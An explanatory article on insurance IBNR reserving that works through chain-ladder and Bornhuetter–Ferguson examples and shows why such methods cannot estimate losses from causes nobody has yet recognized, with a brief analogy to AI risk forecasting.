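# Why statistical IBNR reserving fails for losses from causes not yet recognized

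## Reserves for claims that have happened but not been reported

Incurred but not reported (IBNR) losses have already happened, and an insurer will have to pay for them, but nobody has told the insurer about them yet. Insurers collect premiums first and pay claims later, sometimes decades later, so their accounts must include an estimate of what they still owe, including for injuries and damage they haven't heard of. Actuaries usually estimate this unreported part by projecting forward the way past claims came in, most often with the chain-ladder or Bornhuetter–Ferguson method. Both depend on late claims continuing to arrive much as they did before. When nobody has recognized the cause of a loss, these methods have nothing to project, and forecasts of AI risk that start from recorded incidents may have the same weakness.

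An insurer's reserve is the amount it holds against claims it has yet to pay on cover it has already provided. According to Friedland's textbook for trainee actuaries, *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, New York's insurance law already required a reserve in the 1960s for every loss incurred to date, "whether reported or unreported". Since 1990 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state regulators, has also required most property and casualty insurers (those that cover cars, buildings and liability) to obtain a signed opinion on their reserves from a qualified actuary. So an insurer has to put a number on its unreported losses even when it doesn't know what they will be.

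### One claim from injury to payment

Friedland follows a single car accident through an insurer's books. The policy ran from December 1, 2007 to November 30, 2008. The accident happened on November 15, 2008, and the insurer heard about it on February 20, 2009. A claims adjuster then set a case estimate, the amount the insurer was still expected to pay on the claim, of $15,000. In April the insurer paid $1,500 of medical bills. It doubted the claim, so in May it paid an independent adjuster $500 to investigate. In September its own adjuster raised the case estimate to $30,000. In March 2010 the insurer paid $24,000 for lost wages and more medical care, and closed the file at a total of $26,000. Ten months later it had to reopen the file. By the time it closed the claim for good in March 2012, it had paid $49,000, including $11,000 in defence costs.

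Three months from accident to report is a short delay. *Late claims reserves in reinsurance*, a guide from Swiss Re, a large company that insures insurers, explains why other claims take longer. Owners usually notice property damage within days, but an injured person may feel nothing at first, may not connect a later illness with the accident, or may lack the money for a lawyer. A professional's negligence can go undiscovered for years. With a defective product, someone has to find the fault and the harm, and then prove the link between them. Pollution may take years to seep through soil into a water supply, and some asbestos diseases develop forty years or more after exposure.

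Medical claims give some idea of how long reporting delays usually are. *Trends in Pediatric Malpractice Claims at a Tertiary Children's Hospital* found that patients' families filed the hospital's 99 resolved claims an average of 3.6 years after the event, with the longest gap nearly 30 years. Resolving the claims took another 2.8 years on average. In the Netherlands, *Medical liability claims in gynaecologic care* found a median gap of 442 days for claims over non-surgical treatment, 498 days for claims over surgery and 636 days for claims over diagnosis. The difference between surgery and diagnosis fits the idea that people notice a botched operation sooner than a missed disease, but that doesn't explain why claims over non-surgical treatment came fastest.

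After a claim is reported, other delays follow. Lawyers and doctors gather evidence, an injury has to stabilize before anyone can say what it will cost, and a child's case may have to wait until the child is an adult. Meanwhile, prices and court awards rise. The case estimate also depends on the insurer's practice. Friedland gives the example of a malpractice claim under a policy with a $1 million limit, where the lawyers see an 80% chance of paying nothing and a 20% chance of paying the full limit. Some insurers would enter $0, the most likely result, some would enter $200,000, the probability-weighted average, and some would enter $1 million, the worst case.

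### Ultimate loss, pure IBNR and IBNER

The ultimate loss of a year is its final cost, when the insurer has settled every claim and no file can reopen. For damage to cars, insurers generally know it within a year or two. For US general liability or workers' compensation it may take decades, and insurers speak of such business as "long-tail". Before then the ultimate loss is partly an estimate:

ultimate loss = payments to date + case estimates + IBNR

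IBNR in this formula includes both pure IBNR, which is the cost of claims that nobody has reported yet, and IBNER (incurred but not enough reported), which is further growth in the cost of claims the insurer already has on file. On December 31, 2008, the insurer in Friedland's example had no record of the November crash, so the whole $49,000 was pure IBNR. A year later the insurer had recorded $32,000 for the claim ($2,000 paid and a case estimate of $30,000), and the remaining $17,000 was IBNER.

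Friedland gives a second example, with invented data, that involves several claims. An insurer opens in 2005, and four accidents happen that year. Each figure below is the sum of payments to date and the current case estimate for one accident.

| Claim | End of 2005 | End of 2008 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $620 | +$20 |
| 2 | $500 | $400 | −$100 |
| 3 | $400 | $500 | +$100 |
| 4 | not yet reported | $1,500 | +$1,500 |
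| Total | $1,500 | $3,020 | +$1,520 |

At the end of 2005 the claims files were short by $1,520, judged by what the insurer knew three years later. Only $20 of this was IBNER, because the adjusters' errors on the three known claims nearly cancelled out. The other $1,500 was pure IBNR and came from one accident on October 28 that the insurer didn't hear about until the following May.

IBNER can be negative, since adjusters sometimes guess too high. *Separating True IBNR and IBNER Claims*, a paper on the large claims that insurers pass on to reinsurers, defines the two parts in a way that allows for this. Let X be the total on file for an accident year at a given age, N the amount from newly recorded claims in the following year, and D the decrease on claims already on file. Then

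new X = old X + N − D

For the 2005 accidents, the total at the end of 2006 was $1,500 + $1,000 − $80 = $2,420. Claim 4 had been reported with a case estimate of $1,000, and the older claims had fallen by a combined $80.

Most actuaries work with the sum of the two parts, and plain "IBNR" usually means that sum. *Reserving in Two Steps* (2013) reports that estimating the parts separately gave more accurate results on its sample data, though extracting the data takes extra work. The amounts are large with either approach. Friedland cites figures for the whole US industry showing that case estimates made up less than half of what insurers owed on unpaid claims. The rest was actuaries' estimates of amounts not yet in the claims files.

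### Which year's policy pays

How long a policy year stays open to new claims depends on the policy's wording. An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that happens during the policy period, whenever someone reports it. A claims-made policy covers claims that people bring during the period. *Claims-Made Umbrella Policy Features* (PropertyCasualty360, 2015) gives the example of a loss in 2013 that leads to a claim in 2015. The 2013 policy pays if the coverage is occurrence, and the 2015 policy pays if it is claims-made.

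An insurer that sold occurrence policies in 2013 can't close its books on that year when the year ends or the policies expire, and it can't rewrite the policies later. A typical liability policy covers bodily injury and property damage in general, with some exclusions, and doesn't list the causes of injury that count. If people learn twenty years later that a common product was making its users ill in 2013, the 2013 policies cover those users' claims unless an exclusion applies. The insurer didn't account for such claims when it set its price for that year, and it can't go back and charge more.

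US insurers took on this commitment knowingly, at least in outline. The standard general liability policy moved to the occurrence form in 1966. In *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Ins. Co.* (1995), the California Supreme Court found from the drafting history that the drafters had considered and rejected making cover depend on when the harm came to light. The court also held that where an injury continues or worsens over several policy periods, every policy in force during those periods potentially covers it. A slow disease can therefore lead to claims on many years of old policies at once. *Calif. Long-Tail Ruling Continues Policyholder-Friendly Trend* (Mandelbaum and Goodwin, 2024) describes a policy with no cap on the total number of claims, which Truck Insurance Exchange sold to Kaiser Cement & Gypsum in 1974. The insurer later became responsible for tens of thousands of asbestos claims.

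According to the California Supreme Court, insurers developed claims-made policies so that they could set reserves without worrying about inflation, rising jury awards or wider legal liability after the policy period. The standard US liability policy has had a claims-made version since 1986. When a claims-made year ends, the insurer already knows about nearly all of that year's claims, and most of the remaining uncertainty is IBNER. A new kind of claim can still affect the current year's policies, but the insurer can raise its price or add an exclusion at the next renewal. Occurrence cover costs more for this reason, and insurers that now sell claims-made policies are still exposed to claims on the occurrence policies they sold in earlier decades.

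### The run-off triangle

Actuaries estimate IBNR from past claims arranged in a run-off triangle. Friedland builds one from fifteen invented claims, with the four accidents of 2005 in the top row. The entries are payments to date plus case estimates, in dollars.

| Accident year | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents of 2005 | 1,500 | 2,420 | 2,720 | 3,020 |
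| Accidents of 2006 | 1,150 | 1,840 | 2,070 | |
| Accidents of 2007 | 1,650 | 2,640 | | |
| Accidents of 2008 | 1,740 | | | |

Each row is an accident year, the year in which the losses happened, and covers the same group of accidents from left to right. Each column is an age, counted from the start of the accident year. The diagonals, which run from lower left to upper right, are calendar years. The longest shows the position at the end of 2008, with values of 1,740, 2,640, 2,070 and 3,020. The empty cells at the lower right are for future years, and the projection methods fill them in.

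The diagonals matter because some changes affect every open accident year at once. Suppose a court ruling in 2008 had raised the value of all injury claims. It would have raised losses from 2005 accidents at 48 months, from 2006 accidents at 36 months, and so on down the diagonal. Actuaries call this a calendar-year effect. Inflation is the usual example, and Swiss Re warns that its effects along the diagonals are often hard to identify.

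One of the fifteen claims is missing from the table. The accident happened on October 15, 2008, but the insurer first heard about it on February 2, 2009. The 1,740 in the bottom row comes from the other three accidents of 2008. An actuary can't see the missing claim in this triangle, but can see that the totals for earlier years kept growing after their first twelve months, and can allow for similar growth.

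The layout also assumes that each loss can be dated. For diseases and pollution, the date is often unclear. Swiss Re advises that accident years then lose their meaning and that an actuary may have to sort claims by notification date instead. This helps to check the case estimates, but it can't produce a figure for pure IBNR because the table leaves out claims that haven't been notified.

### When the reserve is wrong

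A reserve that is too low makes past business look more profitable than it was. Friedland describes how an insurer misled by these results can cut its prices, attract more customers and sell more policies at a loss, eventually putting its solvency at risk. Because the accounts look healthy, the regulator may step in too late to help.

The Australian insurer HIH failed in much this way. At the end of 2000 it put its outstanding claims at A$3.1 billion. According to PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003), that figure was later estimated to be too low by as much as A$4.3 billion, a shortfall that would exceed the reserve itself. Liquidators took over in March 2001. The Australian Treasury, in *Aftermath of the HIH collapse*, explains that HIH had charged too little and reserved too little, particularly for long-tail claims, and had been paying old claims out of current income. In Queensland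 alone, car accident victims were left waiting for medical procedures worth A$190 million. Elsewhere, the price of professional indemnity cover rose by as much as 1,000% in a year for some accountants. Reserving wasn't HIH's only problem, since it also had a weak board and had made a disastrous acquisition. But the main causes that the Treasury lists don't include any new kind of loss.

Reserving too much also harms an insurer, though more slowly. An insurer that overestimates its claims may raise prices unnecessarily and lose customers, or pull out of a profitable line of business. Capital that backs an inflated reserve can't support new policies or go to shareholders. Where additions to reserves reduce taxable profit, an inflated reserve also postpones tax, which gives tax authorities a reason to object. An insurer therefore can't deal with unknown losses simply by reserving much more.

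### Familiar claims and unrecognized causes

At the end of 2008 the insurer in Friedland's first example did not know about the November crash. It could still hold a sensible reserve for the claim, as one of many, because a car insurer has years of records showing how many drivers report late, how late they are, and roughly what their claims cost.

Suppose that in 2008 workers at a factory breathe a dust that will make some of them ill in 2035, and no doctor, employer or insurer suspects it. The dust is an unrecognized cause, an active source of insured loss that nobody has identified. If the injury starts with the exposure, as some US courts have held for asbestos, the loss already falls on the 2008 occurrence policies and is IBNR by the same definition as the crash. But the insurer's records of late-reported burns and falls contain no information about how many people breathed the dust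 or how ill they will become.

Swiss Re's reasons for late reporting don't distinguish between causes that doctors know about and causes that nobody has recognized. For example, "the claimant may not realise the connection" applies both to a retired worker who has never heard that his old trade causes lung disease, although his doctor has, and to a worker whose doctor couldn't have told him because nobody knew. Once doctors know about a cause, other workers have usually claimed already and an actuary can measure how long such claims take to arrive, but until someone recognizes the cause, there are no such claims to measure.

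## The chain-ladder method and what it assumes

An actuary using the chain-ladder method fills in the empty corner of a run-off triangle by multiplication. If claims from earlier accident years grew by half between two ages, the actuary assumes that claims from later years will grow by half between the same two ages. The invented triangle below shows cumulative reported claims (payments to date plus case estimates) in millions. Age 1 is the end of the accident year, age 2 is a year later, and so on.

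| Accident year | Age 1 | Age 2 | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 150 | 180 | 198 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 165 | 198 | |
| Year 3 | 120 | 180 | | |
| Year 4 | 130 | | | |

Assume for now that claims stop growing after age 4, so that year 1's 198 is final. Years 1, 2 and 3 have all gone from age 1 to age 2. Together they had 100 + 110 + 120 = 330 at age 1 and 150 + 165 + 180 = 495 at age 2, so the development factor for this step is

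495 ÷ 330 = 1.5

Only years 1 and 2 have reached age 3, so the next factor is (180 + 198) ÷ (150 + 165) = 1.2. Only year 1 has reached age 4, so the last factor is 198 ÷ 180 = 1.1. The actuary then multiplies each year's latest figure by the factors for its remaining steps.

| Accident year | Reported to date | Factors still to come | Estimated ultimate | IBNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 198 | none | 198.0 | 0.0 |
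| Year 2 | 198 | 1.1 | 217.8 | 19.8 |
| Year 3 | 180 | 1.2 × 1.1 | 237.6 | 57.6 |
| Year 4 | 130 | 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 | 257.4 | 127.4 |
| Total | 706 | | 910.8 | 204.8 |

The total of 204.8 million includes both pure IBNR and IBNER. More than 60% of it is for year 4, and that part depends on a single figure, the 130 million reported so far. If the insurer had recorded 140 million by the same date, the estimated ultimate for year 4 would be 277.2 million instead of 257.4 million.

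### The general formula and the tail factor

Write C(i,k) for the cumulative claims of accident year i at age k, and n for the number of accident years. The development factor from age k to age k+1 is

f(k) = (C(1,k+1) + … + C(n−k,k+1)) ÷ (C(1,k) + … + C(n−k,k))

and the estimated ultimate loss of year i is its latest figure times the remaining factors:

ultimate loss of year i = C(i,n+1−i) × f(n+1−i) × … × f(n−1)

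This version of f(k) is a volume-weighted average, which gives more weight to accident years with more claims. Friedland lists several alternatives, such as a simple average or one that drops the highest and lowest values. Many actuaries use only the latest three or five years, so the factors reflect recent changes sooner but are less stable. The choice makes no difference in the invented triangle, because every accident year grew by the same proportion at each step. With real data the averages differ, and the actuary compares them and selects a factor by judgment.

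In long-tail business, claims often keep growing after the last column, so the actuary multiplies every ultimate by a tail factor. A tail factor of 1.05 would raise each ultimate in the example by 5%, including year 1's, and would raise the total IBNR by 22%, from 204.8 to 250.3 million. But no accident year in the triangle is old enough to show what the tail factor should be, so actuaries have to extend the trend of the earlier factors or take a figure from someone else's older data. Dahms (2021), in the ETH Zurich lecture notes *Stochastic Reserving*, assumes no growth beyond the last column. Gary Venter, introducing a Casualty Actuarial Society collection of papers on reserve variability (1994), listed the tail among the unsolved problems and warned that the uncertainty there "can be substantial".

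### Why it became standard, and when it works

The chain-ladder method needs one table of totals and some arithmetic. The actuary doesn't have to know how many policies the insurer sold or how claim sizes vary. Actuarial Review's *Actuarial Expertise* reports that chain-ladder was the most common method for setting reserves in a 2016 survey of 42 countries, which together accounted for 87% of the world's non-life premiums. Bornhuetter–Ferguson was second. Actuaries Digital's *Insights from the 2024 Survey of General Insurance Reserving Practices in Australia* (2025) gives the same order, though only 29 people responded to that survey.

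Statisticians have built models that follow each claim separately, but few insurers use them. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) cites a 2016 survey report in which such models were virtually absent among insurers worldwide. The paper attributes this to the extra work, to assumptions that may be questionable, and to regulators' lack of agreement on how to build the models. Thomas Mack, an actuary at the reinsurer Munich Re, argues in *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) that simplicity is also useful in itself, because people who use a simple method know exactly how it works and where it is weak, and can explain it to colleagues who aren't actuaries.

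The method suits car insurance well. In Friedland's figures for the whole US private car market, reported claims for accident years 2002 to 2006 grew by a factor of between 1.159 and 1.184 from 12 to 24 months. From 24 to 36 months, the factors for accident years 2001 to 2005 were all between 1.055 and 1.062. With millions of similar claims and so little variation, an actuary has good reason to expect the next factor to be close to the last few.

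Friedland says this kind of stability requires that the insurer process claims consistently and that the mix of claim types, the policy limits and the amount of each claim passed to reinsurers stay about the same. The law also has to be reasonably stable, since a reform or a court decision can change what claims are worth. If the insurer in the invented triangle had started selling more liability cover in year 4, more of that year's claims would be slow ones, and a factor of 1.5 from earlier years would be too low.

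Friedland also gives an unstable example, an insurer called XYZ that brought in a new claims system and began to settle car injury claims faster. For accidents in 2002 to 2005, XYZ had closed about 14% of the reported claims by the end of the accident year. For 2008 it had closed nearly 27%. A chain-ladder on XYZ's payments would apply factors from years when the insurer paid slowly to a year when it paid quickly, and would probably overestimate the ultimate loss. The calculation doesn't reveal this problem, so the actuary has to talk to the claims department or compare several triangles to find it.

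### Mack's three assumptions

In *Distribution-free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, Mack (1993) worked backwards from the chain-ladder formulas and found three assumptions that must be true of the claims for the calculation to make sense. Many actuaries had thought the method assumed almost nothing because it is so simple.

**Expected claims at the next age are proportional to claims to date.** In symbols,

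E(C(i,k+1) | C(i,1), …, C(i,k)) = f(k) × C(i,k)

where E is the expected value and the bar means "given". Once the actuary knows where an accident year stands at age k, how it got there doesn't matter. Year 3 went from 120 to 180. If it had started at 90 and doubled to 180, the forecast for age 3 would still be 180 × 1.2 = 216. Sometimes a big jump only means that claims came in early, so that a smaller increase tends to follow. Mack advises against using the method for business that behaves like this.

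**The variance is also proportional to claims to date.** In symbols,

Var(C(i,k+1) | C(i,1), …, C(i,k)) = σ²(k) × C(i,k)

where σ²(k) is a constant for each age. An accident year with four times the claims has four times the variance at the next age. Its standard deviation is therefore only twice as large, and its growth factor is steadier. This is the reason for weighting by volume, since larger years then give more reliable information about the factor. If the standard deviation grew in full proportion to claims, a simple average would be the better choice.

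**Different accident years are independent.** The sets {C(i,1), …, C(i,n)} and {C(j,1), …, C(j,n)} are independent whenever i and j are different years. For example, unusually bad development in accident year 2 must not make bad development in accident year 3 any more or less likely.

Mack proved from the first and third assumptions that the chain-ladder estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. The assumptions can fail in ordinary data. Mack tested them on a triangle of US general liability reinsurance for accident years 1981 to 1990 and found a poor fit at the first step. Accident years that started low tended to grow by more than the factor implied, and those that started high by less. The later steps fitted better, although there was too little data to judge the last few well.

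### What the standard error measures

With all three assumptions, Mack could also calculate how far the estimate is likely to be from the final cost. For accident year i, with U as its estimated ultimate loss, the squared standard error is

U² × the sum, over the ages k still ahead, of (σ²(k) ÷ f(k)²) × (1 ÷ C(i,k) + 1 ÷ S(k))

Here C(i,k) is the year's actual or projected total at age k, and S(k) is the sum of past claims in the denominator of f(k). The term with C(i,k) allows for chance in the year's own future claims. The term with S(k) allows for error in the estimated factor. This error shrinks as the actuary has more past claims to estimate from. Mack's later paper *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* extended the calculation to include a tail factor.

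The actuary estimates σ²(k) from how much the individual growth factors at each age differ from their average. In the invented triangle they don't differ at all, so σ²(k) and the standard error of the 204.8 million are both zero. This only means that past accident years grew in exactly the same way, and an insurer still can't be certain that its reserve is right.

Real triangles give larger figures. Mack compares a fairly regular set of claims with a set of mortgage guarantee claims whose first-step growth factors ranged from about 2 to about 25. The standard error was 13% of the total reserve for the first set and 26% for the mortgage claims. For the newest accident year of the mortgage claims, it was 133% of that year's reserve. On the general liability triangle, the standard error was 52% of a total reserve of about $52 million. From this Mack derives a range of $25 million to $86 million,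 which should contain the final cost 80% of the time if the assumptions hold.

The source of the liability data had already removed asbestos and environmental claims, so that range includes nothing for them. Even if they had been in the triangle, the standard error would only have covered the kind of variation already seen. Mack ends the 1993 paper by warning that standard errors leave out "specification error", the chance that the model is wrong or that the future doesn't follow the past. In the longer paper he calls the emergence of asbestos an extreme example of such a change, and says that modelling it is beyond the paper's scope.

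The choice of model can matter a good deal even without a new kind of claim. In the Casualty Actuarial Society collection, Venter describes a paper in which Roger Hayne counted the disagreement between reserving methods as part of the uncertainty and found that the total uncertainty was significantly larger. Dahms argues that nobody can check an estimate of uncertainty against the real world, because it always comes from a model. That is nearly true for a single triangle, since the insurer sees only one outcome. With triangles from many insurers, however, one can count how often the final cost fell inside the estimated range.

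### A change that affects every accident year at once

A calendar-year effect breaks the independence assumption because it moves all open accident years together. It also breaks the first assumption, since growth then depends on the date as well as on age. Suppose the insurer in the example hasn't paid any of its claims yet, and a court ruling in the latest calendar year raises the value of every claim by 10%. The last diagonal of the triangle becomes 217.8, 217.8, 198 and 143, while the older entries stay the same.

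The correct ultimate losses are now 10% higher, at 1,001.9 million. The insurer already has 776.6 million on file, so it needs IBNR of 225.3 million. But the chain-ladder factors have risen to about 1.55, 1.26 and 1.21, so the method repeats the ruling's one-time increase at every later age. It gives IBNR of 347.0 million, about 54% more than the insurer needs.

If the ruling comes a year later, the method underestimates instead. The triangle does not reflect the ruling, so the estimate stays at 204.8 million when the insurer will need 295.9 million. Steady inflation causes less error than a change in the inflation rate, because the past factors already include it and the method carries it forward at the same rate.

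An actuary can sometimes see a past change in the data. In the altered triangle, the newest factor from age 1 to age 2 is 1.65, while the other two are 1.5. Mack proposes a formal test that marks each factor as above or below the median of its column and counts the marks along each diagonal. If almost all the factors on a diagonal are high, or almost all are low, he suggests giving the unusual ones half their normal weight. At his chosen threshold, the test can only flag a diagonal with at least five usable factors, so it can't flag any in a four-year triangle. No test on past diagonals can detect a change that hasn't reached the data yet.

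### When there are no claims to multiply

Suppose year 4 had no reported claims at all by the end of age 1. The estimated ultimate loss would be

0 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 0

A larger development factor or tail factor wouldn't help, because any factor times zero is zero. The variance is also zero under Mack's assumptions, so the method estimates the ultimate loss, the reserve and the standard error as zero. Mack says this "obviously makes no sense". Years 1 to 3 all had claims, and there is no reason to think year 4 will have none.

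To fix this, he suggests using the experience of earlier accident years, scaled by a measure of volume such as premiums. If year 4 is about as large as year 3, for example, it will probably have about as many claims. This works when the older years contain claims of the same kind.

A class of claims from an unrecognized cause has no such older years. If an actuary could draw up a separate triangle for it, every entry would be zero, and each development factor would be zero divided by zero. The actuary could borrow factors from another class of business, but multiplying them by zero claims would still give an estimate of zero.

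## The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method and where its prior estimate comes from

Chain-ladder multiplies an accident year's claims to date, so its estimates for a recent year with few claims can be very unstable. One of Friedland's examples, reproduced in *Chapter 8* of the manual for chainladder-python, a free reserving program, estimates the ultimate loss for accident year 2008 in two ways. Multiplying the $8.7 million of reported claims by 4, the factor for development still to come, gives $34.8 million. Multiplying the $0.75 million of paid claims by their factor of 90 gives $67.5 million. Another $100,000 payment would have added $9 million to the second estimate.

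Ronald Bornhuetter and Ronald Ferguson had been handling one of the largest IBNR reserves in the United States when they wrote *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972). They argued that a single large claim shouldn't distort the reserve, because such a claim is a matter of chance. For volatile, long-tail or new business, they advised actuaries to base reserves on expected losses rather than on losses reported so far. They also thought this was the prudent choice when in doubt, because the two approaches should give the same result in stable business.

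### The formula, worked for year 4

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimate is

IBNR = expected ultimate loss × share expected to be unreported

The expected ultimate loss is the premium times an expected loss ratio, the percentage of premium that the actuary expects claims to cost in the end. Actuaries call this expected loss a prior estimate because they make it without using the accident year's own claims. The share expected to be unreported is 1 − 1/F, where F is the product of the remaining development factors.

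In the invented triangle, F for year 4 is 1.98. The insurer should therefore have heard about 1/1.98, or 50.5%, of the year's losses by now, with 49.5% still to come. Suppose the premium for year 4 was 360 million and the expected loss ratio is 70%. Then

expected ultimate loss = 360 × 0.70 = 252

IBNR = 252 × (1 − 1/1.98) = 124.7

Adding the 130 million already reported gives an ultimate loss of 254.7 million. Chain-ladder gave IBNR of 127.4 million. The two methods give similar results because the prior estimate implies reported claims of 252 ÷ 1.98 = 127.3 million by the end of age 1, slightly below the actual 130 million.

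They separate when the reported figure changes.

| Year 4 claims reported so far | Chain-ladder IBNR | Bornhuetter–Ferguson IBNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 124.7 |
| 130 | 127.4 | 124.7 |
| 140 | 137.2 | 124.7 |
| 200 | 196.0 | 124.7 |

A year with no reported claims now gets a reasonable reserve, as long as the actuary has a reason to expect losses. But the reserve is also 124.7 million when the insurer already has 200 million in reported claims, and by then most actuaries would want to reconsider the 70%.

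### A weighted average of two estimates

As Mack (2000), in *Credible Claims Reserves*, shows, the Bornhuetter–Ferguson ultimate is an average of the chain-ladder ultimate and the prior estimate. If p is the share of losses that the insurer should have heard about by now,

Bornhuetter–Ferguson ultimate = p × chain-ladder ultimate + (1 − p) × prior estimate

For year 4 this is 0.505 × 257.4 + 0.495 × 252 = 254.7. The weight on chain-ladder rises as the accident year gets older, from 51% for year 4 to 76% for year 3 and 91% for year 2.

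These weights make the method look more responsive than it is. The chain-ladder part of the year 4 average, 0.505 × 257.4, is the 130 already reported, so everything the insurer sets aside for the future comes from the prior estimate.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson knew that the prior estimate could be wrong. They advised insurers to estimate the claims that should be reported in the coming year, compare this estimate with the actual claims every quarter, and adjust the reserve where the difference was credible. The actuary must still decide what a difference means. Hugh White, an actuary who discussed their paper in 1973, gave the example of a year in which reported claims are 8% higher than expected. For year 4, reported claims would be 137.5 million instead of 127.3 million. White listed three possible responses, shown below with the amounts for year 4.

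| Response | Reason | IBNR | Ultimate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reserve by the excess | Claims are being reported faster | 114.5 | 252.0 |
| Leave the reserve alone | The excess is chance, such as one large claim | 124.7 | 262.2 |
| Raise the reserve by 8% | The expected loss was too low | 134.7 | 272.2 |

The Bornhuetter–Ferguson method leaves the reserve unchanged, and the chain-ladder method raises it by 8%. White thought all three answers were reasonable but none was satisfactory without further investigation. He was happy to use expected losses to check a reserve, but he wanted actuaries to avoid using them to set one where possible, because that ignored most of the available information.

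The average also has a Bayesian reading. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior belief and revises it as data arrive, giving the data more weight when they are reliable and the prior is uncertain. *Bayesian over-dispersed Poisson model and the Bornhuetter & Ferguson claims reserving method* (England, Verrall and Wüthrich, 2012) derives both methods from one Bayesian model by choosing different types of prior. The standard formula is only loosely Bayesian, however, because its weights depend only on the age of the accident year. The prior would get a weight of 49.5% whether the actuary based it on thirty years of steady loss ratios or guessed it.

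Mack worked out when each method should be more accurate. Let V be the variance of the true ultimate loss, V₀ the variance of the prior estimate, and A a measure of how irregularly claims are paid over time. Define

t = A ÷ (V + V₀ − A)

Bornhuetter–Ferguson has a smaller mean squared error than chain-ladder until p reaches t, after which chain-ladder has the smaller error. Irregular payments raise t, so Bornhuetter–Ferguson stays more accurate for longer, while an uncertain prior lowers t. Mack knew of companies that simply switched methods at t = 0.5, but he advised estimating t for each type of business.

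He also recommended a compromise that Gunnar Benktander published in 1976, which applies the Bornhuetter–Ferguson formula a second time with the first answer as the new prior. For year 4 this gives 254.7 × 0.495 = 126.1 million, and further repetitions move the answer towards chain-ladder's 127.4 million. In Mack's main example, the standard errors were 21.3% of premium for Bornhuetter–Ferguson, 19.3% for chain-ladder and 17.3% for Benktander's version. A full Bayesian calculation took more work but only reduced the error to 17.0%. These comparisons assume that the prior estimate is right on average, so they don't cover the case where every prior is too low.

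### Where the two inputs come from

Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimates the unreported share of losses from past development. *Relative Unpaid Claims Loss Reserving* (2021) points out that the method still requires the actuary to select development factors, even though it also uses an expected loss. Chainladder-python's *Chapter 9*, which works through Friedland's examples of the method, uses the development patterns already selected for chain-ladder. If those patterns are wrong, the error affects both methods.

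The expected loss ratio can also depend on past claims, though it seems more independent. Mack says it can come from the premium calculation, the insurer's estimate of claims when it set its prices, and pricing actuaries normally start from past claims. In Friedland's example, the selected ratio for accident year 2008 is 80%. The averages for earlier accident years were 79.7% for 2000–2005 and 78.8% for 2001–2006, based on ultimate losses that were projected with the chain-ladder method and scaled to 2008 levels.

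With a premium of $62 million, the 80% ratio gives an expected loss of $49.6 million. Bornhuetter–Ferguson then gives an ultimate loss of $45.9 million from reported claims and $49.8 million from payments, compared with chain-ladder's $34.8 million and $67.5 million. The Bornhuetter–Ferguson estimates are much more stable because the actuary draws on older years of the same business.

The same thing happens in the four-year triangle. Suppose the premiums for years 1 to 3 were 280, 310 and 340 million. Dividing the chain-ladder ultimates by these premiums gives loss ratios of 70.7%, 70.3% and 69.9%, and an actuary could reasonably round the average to 70%. The prior for year 4 then summarizes the chain-ladder results for years 1 to 3. It is independent of year 4's claims, but the premiums are its only information from outside the triangle.

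A change in prices can also make the prior estimate wrong. If competition had forced the insurer to cut its prices by 10% in year 4, the same policies would have brought in premiums of 324 million. Losses would still have been 252 million, or 77.8% of premium. An actuary who kept the old ratio of 70% would expect losses of only 226.8 million and would set IBNR at 112.3 million, about 10% too low.

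An actuary can also choose the ratio out of caution. Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended a high ratio where nobody could estimate it accurately, though not so high as to cause trouble with the tax authorities. In their invented example they used 95% of premium after commission, leaving 5% for overheads. The three oldest accident years had cost between 72% and 87%. Their total IBNR came to $4.21 million, against $3.75 million by chain-ladder. The extra 12% is a useful margin if claims turn out worse than usual, but it isn't an estimate of any particular kind of loss.

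So the prior estimate normally reflects no more kinds of loss than the triangle does. The formula doesn't require this, since it accepts any expected loss, and an actuary who knew of a loss that past claims didn't reflect could add it. Bornhuetter and Ferguson's company did something similar in March 1970, when a mail strike was delaying claims. It was able to set up a special IBNR reserve because everyone knew about the strike.

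### When a whole industry shares a prior that is too low

US insurers badly underestimated their liability claims for accident years 1997 to 2001. *The Ignorance of Crowds*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Cifci, Liu and colleagues, covers three lines of business: workers' compensation, commercial auto, and "other liability", which is mostly general liability cover. For 1999, the worst accident year, the industry-wide loss ratios first reported were lower than the figures of nine years later by 17% for commercial auto, 24% for workers' compensation and 27% for other liability. Over all five years, the initial shortfall in these lines exceeded $30 billion.

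To find out why, the researchers used the run-off triangles that insurers file with US regulators each year, covering 1993 to 2018. For each insurer and line, they calculated what chain-ladder and Bornhuetter–Ferguson would have estimated at the end of each accident year. They used the insurer's average loss ratio over the previous three accident years as the expected loss ratio. They then compared both results with the insurer's posted estimate and with the position nine years later. The table gives the typical errors (root mean squared errors) in percentage points of premium, using triangles of paid claims.

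| | Posted by insurers | Bornhuetter–Ferguson | Chain-ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation, single insurers | 38.7 | 39.4 | 49.5 |
| Workers' compensation, whole industry | 11.3 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Commercial auto, single insurers | 30.2 | 30.3 | 32.7 |
| Commercial auto, whole industry | 7.8 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Other liability, single insurers | 50.2 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| Other liability, whole industry | 15.7 | 13.0 | 14.6 |

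For individual insurers, chain-ladder estimates were the least accurate in every line. Summed across all insurers, they were more accurate than the posted figures in every line, and more accurate than Bornhuetter–Ferguson in workers' compensation and commercial auto. In other liability, they were less accurate than Bornhuetter–Ferguson on paid claims, but more accurate when the triangles also included case estimates. Chain-ladder's advantage over the posted figures was most consistent when losses turned out much worse than the previous year's estimate, as they did from 1997 to 2001.

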